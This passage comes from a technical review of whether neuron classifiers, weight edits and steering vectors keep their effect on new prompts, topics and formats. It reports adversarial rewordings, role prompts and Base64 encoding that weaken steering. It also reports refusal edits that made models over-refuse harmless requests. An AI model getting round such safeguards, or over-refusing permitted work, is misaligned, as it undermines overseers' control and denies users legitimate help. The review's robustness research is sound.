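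However, the domains differ in answer format as well as topic. General-knowledge questions called for free text, law questions for a choice among five options, science questions for a choice among four, finance questions for one of three labels, and moral judgement and code questions for one of two. Transfer was best between law and science (0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other). Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both involve structured reasoning, but law and science are also the only two multiple-choice sets.

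Answer format could also explain why some classifiers did worse than chance. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the classifier built on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that neurons which predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in the other. But both tasks have only two possible answers. If the model's errors on code are mostly one answer, a classifier can predict them by detecting that answer. The same classifier would fall below chance on moral questions if the errors there are mostly the opposite answer. Neurons respond to format too, though Vaddi and Vaddi argue that surface factors such as format can explain differences in behaviour but not differences between neurons.

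Some of the tests were also very small, with 26 to 264 answers each. On the 26 moral judgements available for Llama-3.1-8B, the general-knowledge classifier scored 0.876 and the one built for moral judgement scored 0.805, a difference that is probably noise.

The selected neurons varied even when the domain stayed the same. Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each classifier with five random seeds and measured the overlap between the selected sets as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. The mean overlap was 0.467. Two sets of 100 neurons with that overlap share about 64, so more than a third of each set is different. Finding different neurons in law and finance would therefore not be enough to show that the model's errors have different causes there.

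These results concern detection, but Vaddi and Vaddi also advise anyone suppressing hallucination neurons to choose them separately for each domain, since suppressing the wrong ones might increase errors. They infer this from the classifiers' scores, and their small test of edits doesn't support it. In three models, they scaled the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3 on 200 questions per domain. Setting the neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points in the domain where they had been selected and by 0.01 points elsewhere. Neither tripling the activations nor scaling random neurons had a significant effect. Because the edit had almost no effect in the original domain, the test can't show whether its effects transfer to other domains.

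Vaddi and Vaddi did not train a comparison classifier on dense activations, such as the whole residual stream, so we can't conclude from the fall from 0.783 to 0.563 that neurons transfer worse than directions. The score for a direction fitted to the same answers might have fallen just as far, particularly if the format of the answers caused the drop.

### Different neurons with the same signal

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, kept the format fixed. They built classifiers on three sets of open-ended questions, TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open (questions from the web), and tested each on the others using the model Gemma 3 4B:

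| Built on | Tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | BioASQ | 0.868 | 0.781 |
| TriviaQA | NQ-Open | 0.721 | 0.653 |
| BioASQ | TriviaQA | 0.626 | 0.502 |
| BioASQ | NQ-Open | 0.646 | 0.500 |
| NQ-Open | TriviaQA | 0.684 | 0.622 |
| NQ-Open | BioASQ | 0.809 | 0.540 |

Classifiers have an average AUROC of 0.726 when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, compared with 0.827 when tested on the same dataset. Their margin above chance shrinks by about 31%, compared with 78% in Vaddi and Vaddi's test. The three datasets are also closer in topic than law and code are, so format may not be the whole explanation.

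The results are worse when measured by balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on true answers and on false ones. AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks the answers, while accuracy also depends on the threshold that separates "true" from "false". The BioASQ classifier still ranked answers better than chance on the other two datasets, but it was useless with its original threshold. A detector would need at least a new threshold to work on new text, and setting one requires some labelled examples.

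Few of the selected neurons recurred across datasets. TriviaQA had ten selected neurons and BioASQ had eight. Four were in both sets, far more than expected by chance among 348,160 neurons. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three sets. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 recurred the most. It was selected for TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma, and again for BioASQ in MedGemma, a related medical model.

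The signal is spread over many neurons and each classifier selects only a few of them, so the other neurons have not necessarily lost their role on new questions. The L1 penalty tends to keep one neuron from a group that carries nearly the same information and drop the rest, and small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the classifier had left out. When Cavus and colleagues replaced the penalty with one that spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the selected neurons still ranked among the top ones. This redundancy also explains how a classifier built on NQ-Open could score 0.809 on BioASQ even though the neurons selected on the two datasets did not overlap.

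Editing the selected neurons had little effect. Setting the neurons selected on TriviaQA to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy there from 49.6% to 47.2%, while doing the same to random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the selected neurons have a causal effect, because the drop from the unedited model was statistically significant. But zeroing random neurons produced more than half of that drop, and lower accuracy is the opposite of what someone trying to reduce false answers would want.

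Their scoring counted refusals as wrong answers, which may explain part of this. If the neurons affect willingness to answer, as Gao and colleagues propose, suppressing them could reduce correct answers as well as false ones, and accuracy would fall. Neither Cavus and colleagues nor Vaddi and Vaddi repeated the compliance tests where Gao and colleagues saw their effect.

### Neuron edits that carried over

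A more direct way to choose neurons for an edit is to test what changing them does. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for small sets of units that are sufficient for an output, meaning that when their activations are held fixed, the model gives the same next token even if the prompt changes. The search starts by making many variants of a prompt, with words deleted or replaced. It ranks the units by their contribution to the output and tries them one by one, holding each at 6.5 times its highest activation on the variants. A unit stays in the set if it increases the share of variants that produce the original token. Once that share reaches 90%, the search stops adding units and removes any that aren't needed.

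In Gemma-2-2B, an average of 1.5 units was enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews and 2.8 for completing factual statements. Holding these units fixed, which were chosen by their effect, preserved the output on about 92% of changed prompts, compared with only 31–50% for the three, five or ten units with the largest contributions. The search for units continues until this figure reaches 90%, which makes the 92% less impressive. The changes to the prompts were also mild, such as adding "In fact," at the beginning.

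Yu and colleagues also tried a much larger shift. They used four Chinese prompts to find units that made the model write Chinese, then held those units at fixed values while the model completed English statements. The model continued in Chinese 89.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% for a prompting method. The Chinese text matched the meaning of the English prompts only loosely, with an average similarity of 0.29 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, though the prompting method did slightly worse.

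Yu and colleagues find these units with Circuit Tracer, a tool that replaces parts of the model with components trained to be easier to interpret, so that each unit tends to represent one feature. Editing one of them is therefore closer to steering along a learned direction than to editing a feed-forward neuron, but they didn't compare the method with a steering vector. Their definition of sufficiency also doesn't account for side effects. An edit strong enough to produce the same token after any prompt would satisfy it, and theirs is strong, at 6.5 times the highest recorded activation.

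In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) measured side effects on new inputs. They use "neuron" for one row of a weight matrix and permanently set chosen rows to zero. This is a weight edit, but in practice it is close to a neuron edit. In Llama-3.1-8B, 77.6% of the rows ranked highest by one selection method belonged to the two matrices that compute the activations of feed-forward neurons. Each activation is a product of the two matrices' results, so zeroing a row in either matrix switches a neuron off on every input.

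To make the model refuse harmful requests more often, they compared 64 harmful prompts with 64 matched harmless ones. For each prompt, they took the average logit for words that begin a refusal and subtracted the average for words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They then used two standard attribution methods, which divide a model's output among its internal components, to estimate how much each row lowered this difference. They ranked highest the rows that lowered it on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, and marked down rows that matter to ordinary text.

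For hate and crime, zeroing rows, typically 1–2% of them, raised the refusal rate on new harmful prompts of the same kind from less than 49% to 82–95%, while the edited models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer gave a refusal rate of only about 27%. The intended effect also carried over well to SorryBench, a separate set of harmful requests covering 45 categories, where the edited models refused 76–98%.

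The side effects were much larger on new kinds of input. The unedited model already refused 30% of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, and the edits raised this to 57–88%. Eswar and colleagues had measured at most 8% refusal on harmless prompts matched to their training data, so the increase was almost impossible to predict from that test. Some of the success on SorryBench may come from the same indiscriminate refusal. The edits also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 22–34 percentage points. Edits for medical and legal requests required zeroing 5–10% of the rows, and at the upper end of that range the model could no longer solve any of the mathematics problems.

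Eswar and colleagues also examined whether a stable selection of neurons is also a good one. They ranked rows using 8 text samples and again using 128, then tested each ranking by removing the 30% of rows it placed lowest. Ranking by average activation gave nearly the same order both times (a correlation of 0.994), but removing its lowest rows severely damaged the model. The attribution methods gave less stable rankings, but removing their lowest rows did far less damage. When used to install refusal, average activation instead lowered the refusal rate for hate from 49% to 12%.

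Conversely, the two attribution methods shared only 3–6% of their top rows, but both installed refusal. Different sets of neurons can produce the same behaviour, so the unstable selections that Vaddi and Vaddi found do not prove that a neuron edit must fail on new inputs. Researchers have to test the chosen set directly. A May 2026 study of seven models reports that refusal depends on individual neurons, although how few components are needed is still contested.

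### Neuron readings with a margin of error

Much of this evidence is hard to interpret because nobody measured how much the set of selected neurons would change with another sample of the same text or with a different mix of texts. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) proposes a way to measure both, using the example of Python in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained largely on code.

To find the neurons that respond to a "for" loop, he generates three sets of prompts. Set A contains loops. Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as inside a comment. Set C is ordinary code, from which he takes each neuron's mean activation μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ at comparable positions. Everything else about the prompts, including variable names, length and surrounding code, varies at rates measured in a large collection of real programs. The reading for neuron j is then

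mean of zⱼ over A − mean of zⱼ over B, where zⱼ = (aⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ

A reading of 2 means that the neuron's response to a loop is two of its usual standard deviations higher than its response to the bare word. The loop's profile is the list of readings for all 147,456 neurons.

Wilam generates the prompts twice and uses the difference between the two profiles as a unit of noise. Of its nine checks on the readings, two can rule out using the method by testing whether shuffling the labels A and B, or comparing two halves of the same set, produces a similar profile. The other seven limit the conclusions, for example by showing which profiles depend on prompt length.

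New prompts from the same distribution gave almost the same neuron profiles, with a median cosine of 0.986 across 188 elements of Python. Changing the proportions of the surrounding features moved the profiles by a median of 2.34 noise units, and only 4 of the 188 stayed within one unit. Combining the two medians gives a cosine of roughly 0.92 between the profiles before and after the change, so the distribution shift had a clear effect on neuron readings, but the profiles remained similar.

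The set of neurons with the strongest readings changed much more when the same word had a different role. Python also uses "for" inside comprehensions, which build a list in a single expression. The top 5% of neurons for loops and the top 5% for comprehensions overlapped by about 25%, compared with 5% expected by chance and 87% for two samples of the same kind of loop. Even loops at the start of a line and indented loops overlapped by only 49%, partly because the model represents the indented word as a different token.

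Where Python's grammar determines the next token, switching off the top neurons also raised the model's prediction error more than switching off random neurons did for 14 of the 16 elements that allowed this test. Wilam used prompts from the original distribution here, so we don't know whether the effect would survive a change in the mix. The method also hasn't been tested on a second model, on ordinary language or on longer texts, since half of the prompts had 55 tokens or fewer.

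## Do edits to weights hold beyond the prompts they were made for?

Most research on weight edits has focused on changing single facts, such as the city where a landmark stands. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which is based on a theory of how a model looks up facts. That theory also predicts which new prompts an edit will affect.

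### How ROME writes a fact into a layer

To choose a layer, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They then added noise to the encoding of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Keeping the noise, they restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of the probability returned. Restoring the hidden state h in layer 15 at the last token of the name brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs brought back up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. From this procedure, called causal tracing, they concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the last token of the subject's name.

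The output vectors of a block's neurons form the columns of a matrix W, which turns the list of activations into the block's output. Meng and colleagues treat the list of activations as a key k and the output Wk as the value stored under it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris then means finding its key k* and putting a new value v* there. To get k*, they average the activations at the end of the name over texts with random openings. For v*, they search for an output that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "The Space Needle is a". After the rank-one change to W, the output for any key k is

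Wk + s(k)(v* − Wk*), where s(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The number s(k) is the share of the edit that an input receives, and it equals 1 for the stored key. The matrix C records which neurons are active together in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse gives less weight to activity that many keys have in common.

Suppose the block has two neurons, one active for every Seattle landmark and one only for the Space Needle. The Space Needle's key is (3, 1) and Pike Place Market's is (3, 0). If the share depended on a plain dot product with the stored key, the market would get 90% of the edit. With C computed from these two keys, C⁻¹k* = (0, 1), so s(k) is the second neuron's activation and the market gets none of the edit. But the edit then depends entirely on that neuron. If another name for the tower gives the key (3, 0.4), the edit has only 40% of its strength there. If an unusual text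 about the market gives (3, 0.3), the market gets 30% of the edit.

ROME changes the output vectors of many neurons in a layer at once, each by a multiple of the same vector. The edit therefore extends across the whole block, though people often call it local.

### The Space Needle in Paris

An edit made on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" also applies in full to "The Space Needle stands in the city of". GPT-style models compute each token's state only from that token and earlier ones, so the key at "Needle" is identical in both prompts. Words before the name do change the key, so ROME averages the key over random openings.

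The prompt "Pike Place Market is in the city of", about a neighbouring subject, should still produce "Seattle", and will if its key gives a small enough s(k). Answers to other questions about the Space Needle are harder to preserve. In "The Space Needle was designed by", the model processes the whole name before the question, so this prompt also receives the full edit. Only the search for v* protects the answer, and the penalty in that search covers a single continuation.

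After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should also say that visitors there need euros. The new value reaches the later layers in full, but Meng and colleagues chose it to produce the word "Paris", and their search did not reward getting the currency right. If the question mentions "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair" instead of naming the Space Needle, the key may be so different that the model fails to retrieve even "Paris".

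Meng and colleagues tested rewordings and neighbouring subjects on CounterFact, their dataset of false facts. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 100% of edited prompts and 96.4% of rewordings. For neighbouring subjects, the old answer should remain more probable, and it did in 75.4% of cases, close to the unedited model's 78.1%. After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, it did in only 40.4%. These percentages count any difference in probability, however small. On average, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 percentage points on edited prompts but by 62.7 on rewordings.

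### Facts in single neurons

Before ROME, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts in individual neurons of BERT. They wrote each of 27,738 facts as several fill-in-the-blank prompts. To score a neuron on a prompt, they gradually raised its activation from zero to its normal value and added up the resulting changes in the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly on most of a fact's prompts, about four per fact. Setting these "knowledge neurons" to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% of its original value on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen for high activation had almost no effect.

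The knowledge neurons also responded to new text. Their average activation was 0.485 on web pages that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on pages selected only for mentioning the first half.

Rewriting facts through these neurons worked less well. Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word vector from the neurons' output vectors and added eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. When Meng and colleagues tried the method on CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without an edit. Since the edit hardly worked on its original prompts, we can't tell from this result whether successful neuron edits carry over to new prompts.

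Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. In BERT, it found the same neuron for every tested combination of a noun with "these" or "those". Switching this neuron off also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely, so its effect extended beyond the words used to find it. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't a plural word but tends to precede plural nouns. Edits of this kind reversed BERT's choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward weights store patterns of word use, which they don't count as knowledge.

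They make a similar argument about ROME. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Both failures are consistent with the formula, because the reversed prompt doesn't contain "Canada" and "tooth pain" ends in a different token from "toothache", so neither prompt need produce the stored key. Meng and colleagues had acknowledged that each direction of a fact needs its own edit. Whether such one-way associations count as knowledge depends partly on the definition, but the failures matter to anyone relying on the edit.

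### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They traced 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used ROME to edit each fact in nine layers. The correlation between the strength of the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

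ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Success varied more in these tests, yet tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. Scores for rewordings and neighbouring subjects led to the same conclusion.

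Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. The layer where a fact is easiest to find may be no better than others for changing it. Similarly, the direction that best detects a concept may not steer it.

### Consequences of a changed fact

If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, other facts about it must change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark to test such consequences. They scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions for which the model already knew the relevant facts. Even so, the average accuracy of three weight editors ranged from 38% to 66% across models.

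In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 37.9% on two-step questions that depend on the new answer, like the one about currency, and 37.7% on questions that describe the subject without naming it. It scored 37.6% on facts about the subject that should have stayed the same, which means the model lost more than 60% of the correct answers it had given to those questions before the edit. One would expect this weakness from a key that doesn't depend on the question.

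Edits failed much less often when prompts used other names for the subject, with accuracies of at least 86.8% in every setting. Most of these names probably produce keys close to the stored one, unlike "tooth pain".

Cohen and colleagues examined 200 cases in which a ROME edit to LLaMA failed to spread. The model kept the old answer in only 20.5% of them, gave a non-answer such as "unknown" in 45%, and produced something wrong or irrelevant in the rest. Writing the new fact into the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. Its average score on the benchmark was 29 points higher than ROME's in LLaMA and more than 10 points higher in the larger GPT-NeoX.

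### Scores under realistic generation

Many tests of editing methods give the model help it wouldn't have in use, by feeding it the correct tokens while it answers and cutting its output off at the length of the right answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed this help in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They took questions that a model had got wrong from three ordinary question-answering datasets, edited in the correct answers, and had another language model judge the edited model's freely written replies. In Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods succeeded in 38.5% of cases on average, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations.

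They also changed the test conditions one at a time on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 questions. The table includes two more editors: MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, and GRACE, which stores edits in a separate memory and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each row adds one condition to those above it, and the figures are success rates in per cent.

| Test condition | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | GRACE |
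|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt, usual scoring | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 41.2 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 3.6 |
| Language model judges the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 0.3 |
| No cut-off at the right length | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 0.0 |

The added instruction is the only change to the input, and it lowers ROME's score by 5.5 points. The largest drop, 22.7 points, comes from letting the model keep writing after the answer, because it often repeats itself or adds something false. Without the instruction, ROME's score under these realistic conditions was even lower, at 47.8%. Most of the gap between the old and new scores therefore arises because the edits were already much weaker on their original prompts than the usual scoring suggested, not because they failed to transfer.

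Rewording the question lowers edit success further. Under realistic scoring, ROME's success rate fell from 58.5% to 41.1% in Llama-2-7b-chat (70% retained) and from 69.1% to 57.0% in Llama-3-8B (82% retained). Fine-tuning retained 92% of its success in Llama-2-7b-chat and all of it in Llama-3-8B. This difference might suggest that an edit aimed less precisely at one key works better with new wording, though on CounterFact both methods retained only about half of their success in Llama-2-7b-chat.

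### Many edits to one model

Making many edits does far more damage than rewording the prompt. Suppose each edit has 2% of its full effect on an unrelated prompt. A thousand edits would add up to about 0.02 × √1000 ≈ 0.63 of a full edit if their effects point in random directions, and to 0.02 × 1000 = 20 full edits if they all point the same way.

Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another in three models. Under realistic scoring, only 0.1% of ROME's edits still worked, and its score for preserving unrelated answers was at most 2.8%. Fine-tuning did better, with 23–53% of edits still working, but it preserved at most 20.4% of unrelated answers. Meng and colleagues had intended ROME only for single edits and designed MEMIT for many. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in a single batch, but none of the methods Yang and colleagues tested in batches reached 30% after 1,000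 edits.

Some newer editors are designed to keep edits from changing unrelated answers. GRACE, for example, preserved those answers perfectly through all 1,000 edits, but only about 2% of its edits worked under realistic conditions.

AlphaEdit instead restricts the change in W to directions perpendicular to every key in a protected set (the keys' null space), so the edited matrix gives exactly the same output as before for those keys. In the two-neuron example, this would protect Pike Place Market's usual key (3, 0) but not the unusual (3, 0.3), so the protection depends on how well the sample of keys covers later inputs. The constraint by itself also doesn't help an edit carry over to reworded prompts or two-step questions. Yang and colleagues mention AlphaEdit as an attempt to reduce side effects but did not test it, so it may withstand repeated edits better than ROME did.

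*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites other editors that deal with related facts. MEMIT-Merge addresses conflicts between several edits to one subject. In ROME's formula, for example, two new facts about the Space Needle would need different values under the same key. ChainEdit uses logical rules to carry an edit to the facts that follow from it.

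### Editing behaviour through weights

Failure rates for fact edits and behaviour edits cannot be compared directly because the edits have different aims. A fact edit should change one answer and its consequences but leave facts about similar subjects unchanged. An edit that makes a model more truthful should affect its answers to almost every question. A 41% success rate on reworded questions therefore can't be ranked against a relative steerability of 0.6. ROME's poor results on two-step questions also aren't evidence that steering vectors transfer better, because a vector that strengthens refusal has no chain of facts to update.

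Weight edits can also target behaviour, however. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turn steering vectors into changes to chosen attention heads and neurons. For each attention and feed-forward block, they take the difference in means, v, between its outputs in replies with and without a behaviour. Each head or neuron then receives a score g, the cosine between v and its average output. The score determines the size of a rank-one change to that component:

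λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The constants ρ and α control how strong the edit is and how many components it changes. With ρ = 1 and α = 0.2, a component with a score of 0.15 is unchanged, while one with a score of 0.6 gets a change of size (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5.

For a neuron, the rule adds a multiple of v to its output vector wⱼ. This adds the same multiple of v, scaled by the neuron's activation aⱼ, to the residual stream. Steer2Edit therefore pushes along v as ordinary steering does, but how strongly it pushes depends on which of the chosen components are active. Sun and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an ordinary steering vector treats all tokens alike and can interfere with unrelated features.

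A weight edit may not hold on new inputs because its effect depends on the activations of the chosen neurons. If one of these neurons is inactive on a new topic, it contributes nothing to the effect, and if its activation changes sign, its contribution reverses. The scores used to choose components are also based on average activations, so a different mix of text could lead to different choices.

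Sun and colleagues report that, at equal performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit beats the strongest steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. These gains measure the balance between the intended behaviour and general performance, not transfer to new kinds of input.

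## How well do steering vectors work when the prompt, topic or format changes?

Tan and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether steering vectors keep their effect when the prompt changes. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. A language model wrote most of the sets, each to probe a single trait, such as narcissism, an interest in science or a desire for power. A typical set has 1,000 questions. They built the vector from 40% of these, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the rest.

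### Instructions for and against the behaviour

For each trait, Tan and colleagues added to the prompt either a sentence that encourages it, such as "You want to acquire more power and influence in the world", or one that discourages it. Two of their four tests used vectors built from plain prompts. The other two used vectors built from prompts with a system message that contradicted the sentence in the test.

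Behaviours that were easy to steer on the original prompts were mostly easy to steer on the changed ones. The rank correlation between steerability (a behaviour's slope against steering strength) before and after the change was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, where 1 would mean that the behaviours kept exactly the same order.

Rank correlation depends only on the order of the behaviours' slopes, so a high value doesn't show that the effect keeps its size. If five behaviours had slopes of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the original prompts and a new instruction cut every slope by 80%, the rank correlation would still be 1. It would also be 1 if the instruction lowered every slope by 3, although two behaviours would then move the wrong way and a third wouldn't move at all. An ordinary correlation coefficient would be 1 in both cases too. Correlations also stay high more easily when the original slopes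 differ widely, as these did, because moderate losses then seldom change the order.

Tan and colleagues say that steerability was lower on average after the change, particularly in Qwen, but they don't say by how much. Some behaviours became much harder to steer and others much easier. Their conclusion that vectors generalise "reasonably well" therefore applies to which behaviours remain steerable. Someone who has fixed a steering strength in advance also needs to know how large the effect will be, which the correlations don't show.

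The changes were also fairly mild, since the topic and answer format stayed the same and the models only had to choose between two options. Tan and colleagues defend the multiple-choice format by citing earlier work in which its results generally agreed with those from open-ended writing, but they did not check whether this agreement holds when the instructions change.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

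Steering was unreliable even when the instructions stayed the same. The slopes for individual questions clustered around one value for some behaviours, but for others, such as a preference for short-term rewards, they formed two clusters, one of which was sometimes below zero. On several datasets, nearly half the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

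A steering vector that also favours one answer letter could produce this pattern. Suppose that each unit of steering strength adds 1 logit to the answer that shows the behaviour and 2 logits to whichever answer is labelled B. The slope is then 1 + 2 = 3 when the answer that shows the behaviour is B, and 1 − 2 = −1 when it is A. If letters are assigned at random, the average slope is 1, which looks like modest success even though half the inputs are anti-steerable.

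On some datasets, though, the letter biases that Tan and colleagues found leave most of the variation unexplained. The usual correction for a model's bias towards one letter would not help, because it shifts the difference between the two answers' logits by the same amount at every steering strength. The slope of that difference against steering strength therefore doesn't change. When they searched all the layers again for the behaviours that responded worst, the best layer was the same as before, so they had not been steering these behaviours at the wrong layer.

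The variation between inputs remained after the instructions changed. The size of this variation before and after the change had a rank correlation of 0.535 in Llama and 0.341 in Qwen. The variation was perhaps slightly smaller afterwards, but this may only reflect weaker steering overall.

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports the same difficulty. Steering at the usual strengths had little effect on about a quarter of the prompts. A strength of 8 almost always moved the logits, but the resulting text was often incoherent or off topic.

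The same paper also tested vectors on datasets other than the ones they came from. For six of seven target datasets, the vector that most reliably moved answers in the right direction had been built for a different behaviour. In one case, the cosine similarity between the two datasets was −0.42. This suggests that the vectors work partly through something the datasets share, such as the format of the answers. However, the best vectors moved answers in the right direction only 66–77% of the time, and picking the best of several favours vectors that scored well by chance.

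### Reworded questions

Unlike an added instruction, a rewording that keeps the prompt's meaning shouldn't change the model's answer. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) searched for rewordings that make steering fail. They tested five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions about six traits. They tried the difference in means and three other methods: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which activations vary most; ITI, which uses a trained classifier; and ODESteer, which adapts the edit to each input.

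Three programs alter the questions. One replaces words with synonyms, another changes characters, and the third hides words and has the model BERT fill the gaps. Each program searches for changes that lower the steered model's probability of giving the wanted answer, and stops once that probability drops below 30%. The changes must pass an automatic check that the question's meaning stays close to the original. The steering vector and the layer stay fixed. Because the programs search for worst cases, we can't infer from the results how often an ordinary typo would break steering.

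In the main results, the average probability of the wanted answer was 61–94% before the search and 14–28% after it. Le and Le present this drop as a collapse of steering, but the procedure partly guarantees it, because a search succeeds only if the final probability is below 30%. A rewording can also lower the probability by changing what the unsteered model would answer, even if the vector has as much effect as before.

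Their other main measure does isolate the vector. For each reworded question, they compared the model with and without steering and checked whether the vector still made the wanted answer more likely. The share of questions where it did is the directional robustness. The largest drop, from 74% to 10%, occurred with a PCA vector in Qwen3-14B. This is the source of the paper's headline figure of 64%, which is a drop in percentage points. For vectors made by difference in means, the percentages before and after rewording were:

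| Model | Following a religion | Conscientiousness | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81 → 54 | 97 → 52 | 88 → 45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53 → 48 | 90 → 41 | 81 → 33 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63 → 46 | 49 → 50 | 62 → 50 |

A score of 50% means the vector hurts as often as it helps. A vector that pushed every answer towards "Yes" would score 50% if "Yes" were the wanted answer half the time. The scores below 50% may be partly due to the search, which favours rewordings where the vector happens to work badly. Even so, the drop from 97% to 52% means that someone who can choose the wording can remove most of the vector's benefit.

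The largest model is a poor test of robustness because steering had little effect on it to begin with. On the original questions, the difference-in-means vectors changed its average probability of the wanted answer by at most 5 percentage points for any of the four traits in the main results. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Le and Le had thought this design might protect it.

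They also report that rewording weakened steering on nearly every input. But they counted any decrease, however small, and the share of inputs with a decrease ranged from 45% to 98% across the main results. In the 30-billion-parameter model it was 50–70%, which isn't far from what random variation would produce.

In a separate experiment, Le and Le reworded the questions used to build the vectors and reran LayerNavigator, which automatically picks a layer based on how well it separates positive from negative examples and how consistent the differences are. They write in their summary that the chosen layer moved by up to 17 positions, but their results include average shifts of 20 for PCA vectors in the largest model. With difference in means, the average shift was at most 7.

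The newly chosen layer was usually worse, too. In Qwen3-14B, the layer chosen for difference-in-means vectors was within two layers of the best one before rewording, but 9 to 17 layers away afterward. Choosing a layer on clean data and keeping it fixed would avoid this problem. When the layer was right, vectors built from reworded questions recovered some of their effect on reworded tests, mainly with difference in means and PCA in the larger models.

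The distance a rewording moves a model's activations may not predict whether the answer will change. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Alterations that flipped an answer moved the activations about as far on average as those that didn't (15.2 against 15.6), but in a different direction.

### Roles, templates and encoded text

In practice, nobody can retune a vector for every prompt. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets one steering strength for each method on separate calibration data and keeps it for all later tests. It covers six models of 2 to 13 billion parameters and eight behaviours, again with multiple-choice questions. The later tests give the model a role to play, put the question into a different template, translate it, reduce the number of examples, or encode the question in Base64, which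 turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols.

For difference-in-means vectors, the average probability of the wanted answer, in per cent, was:

| Behaviour and model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, with role | Steered, new template | Steered, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 59 | 78 | 67 | 72 | 49 |
| Hallucination, Llama-2-13B-Chat | 53 | 60 | 55 | 62 | 50 |
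| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 46 | 52 | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| Hallucination, Gemma-7B | 66 | 80 | 75 | 78 | 49 |
| Refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 65 | 77 | 80 | 79 | 51 |
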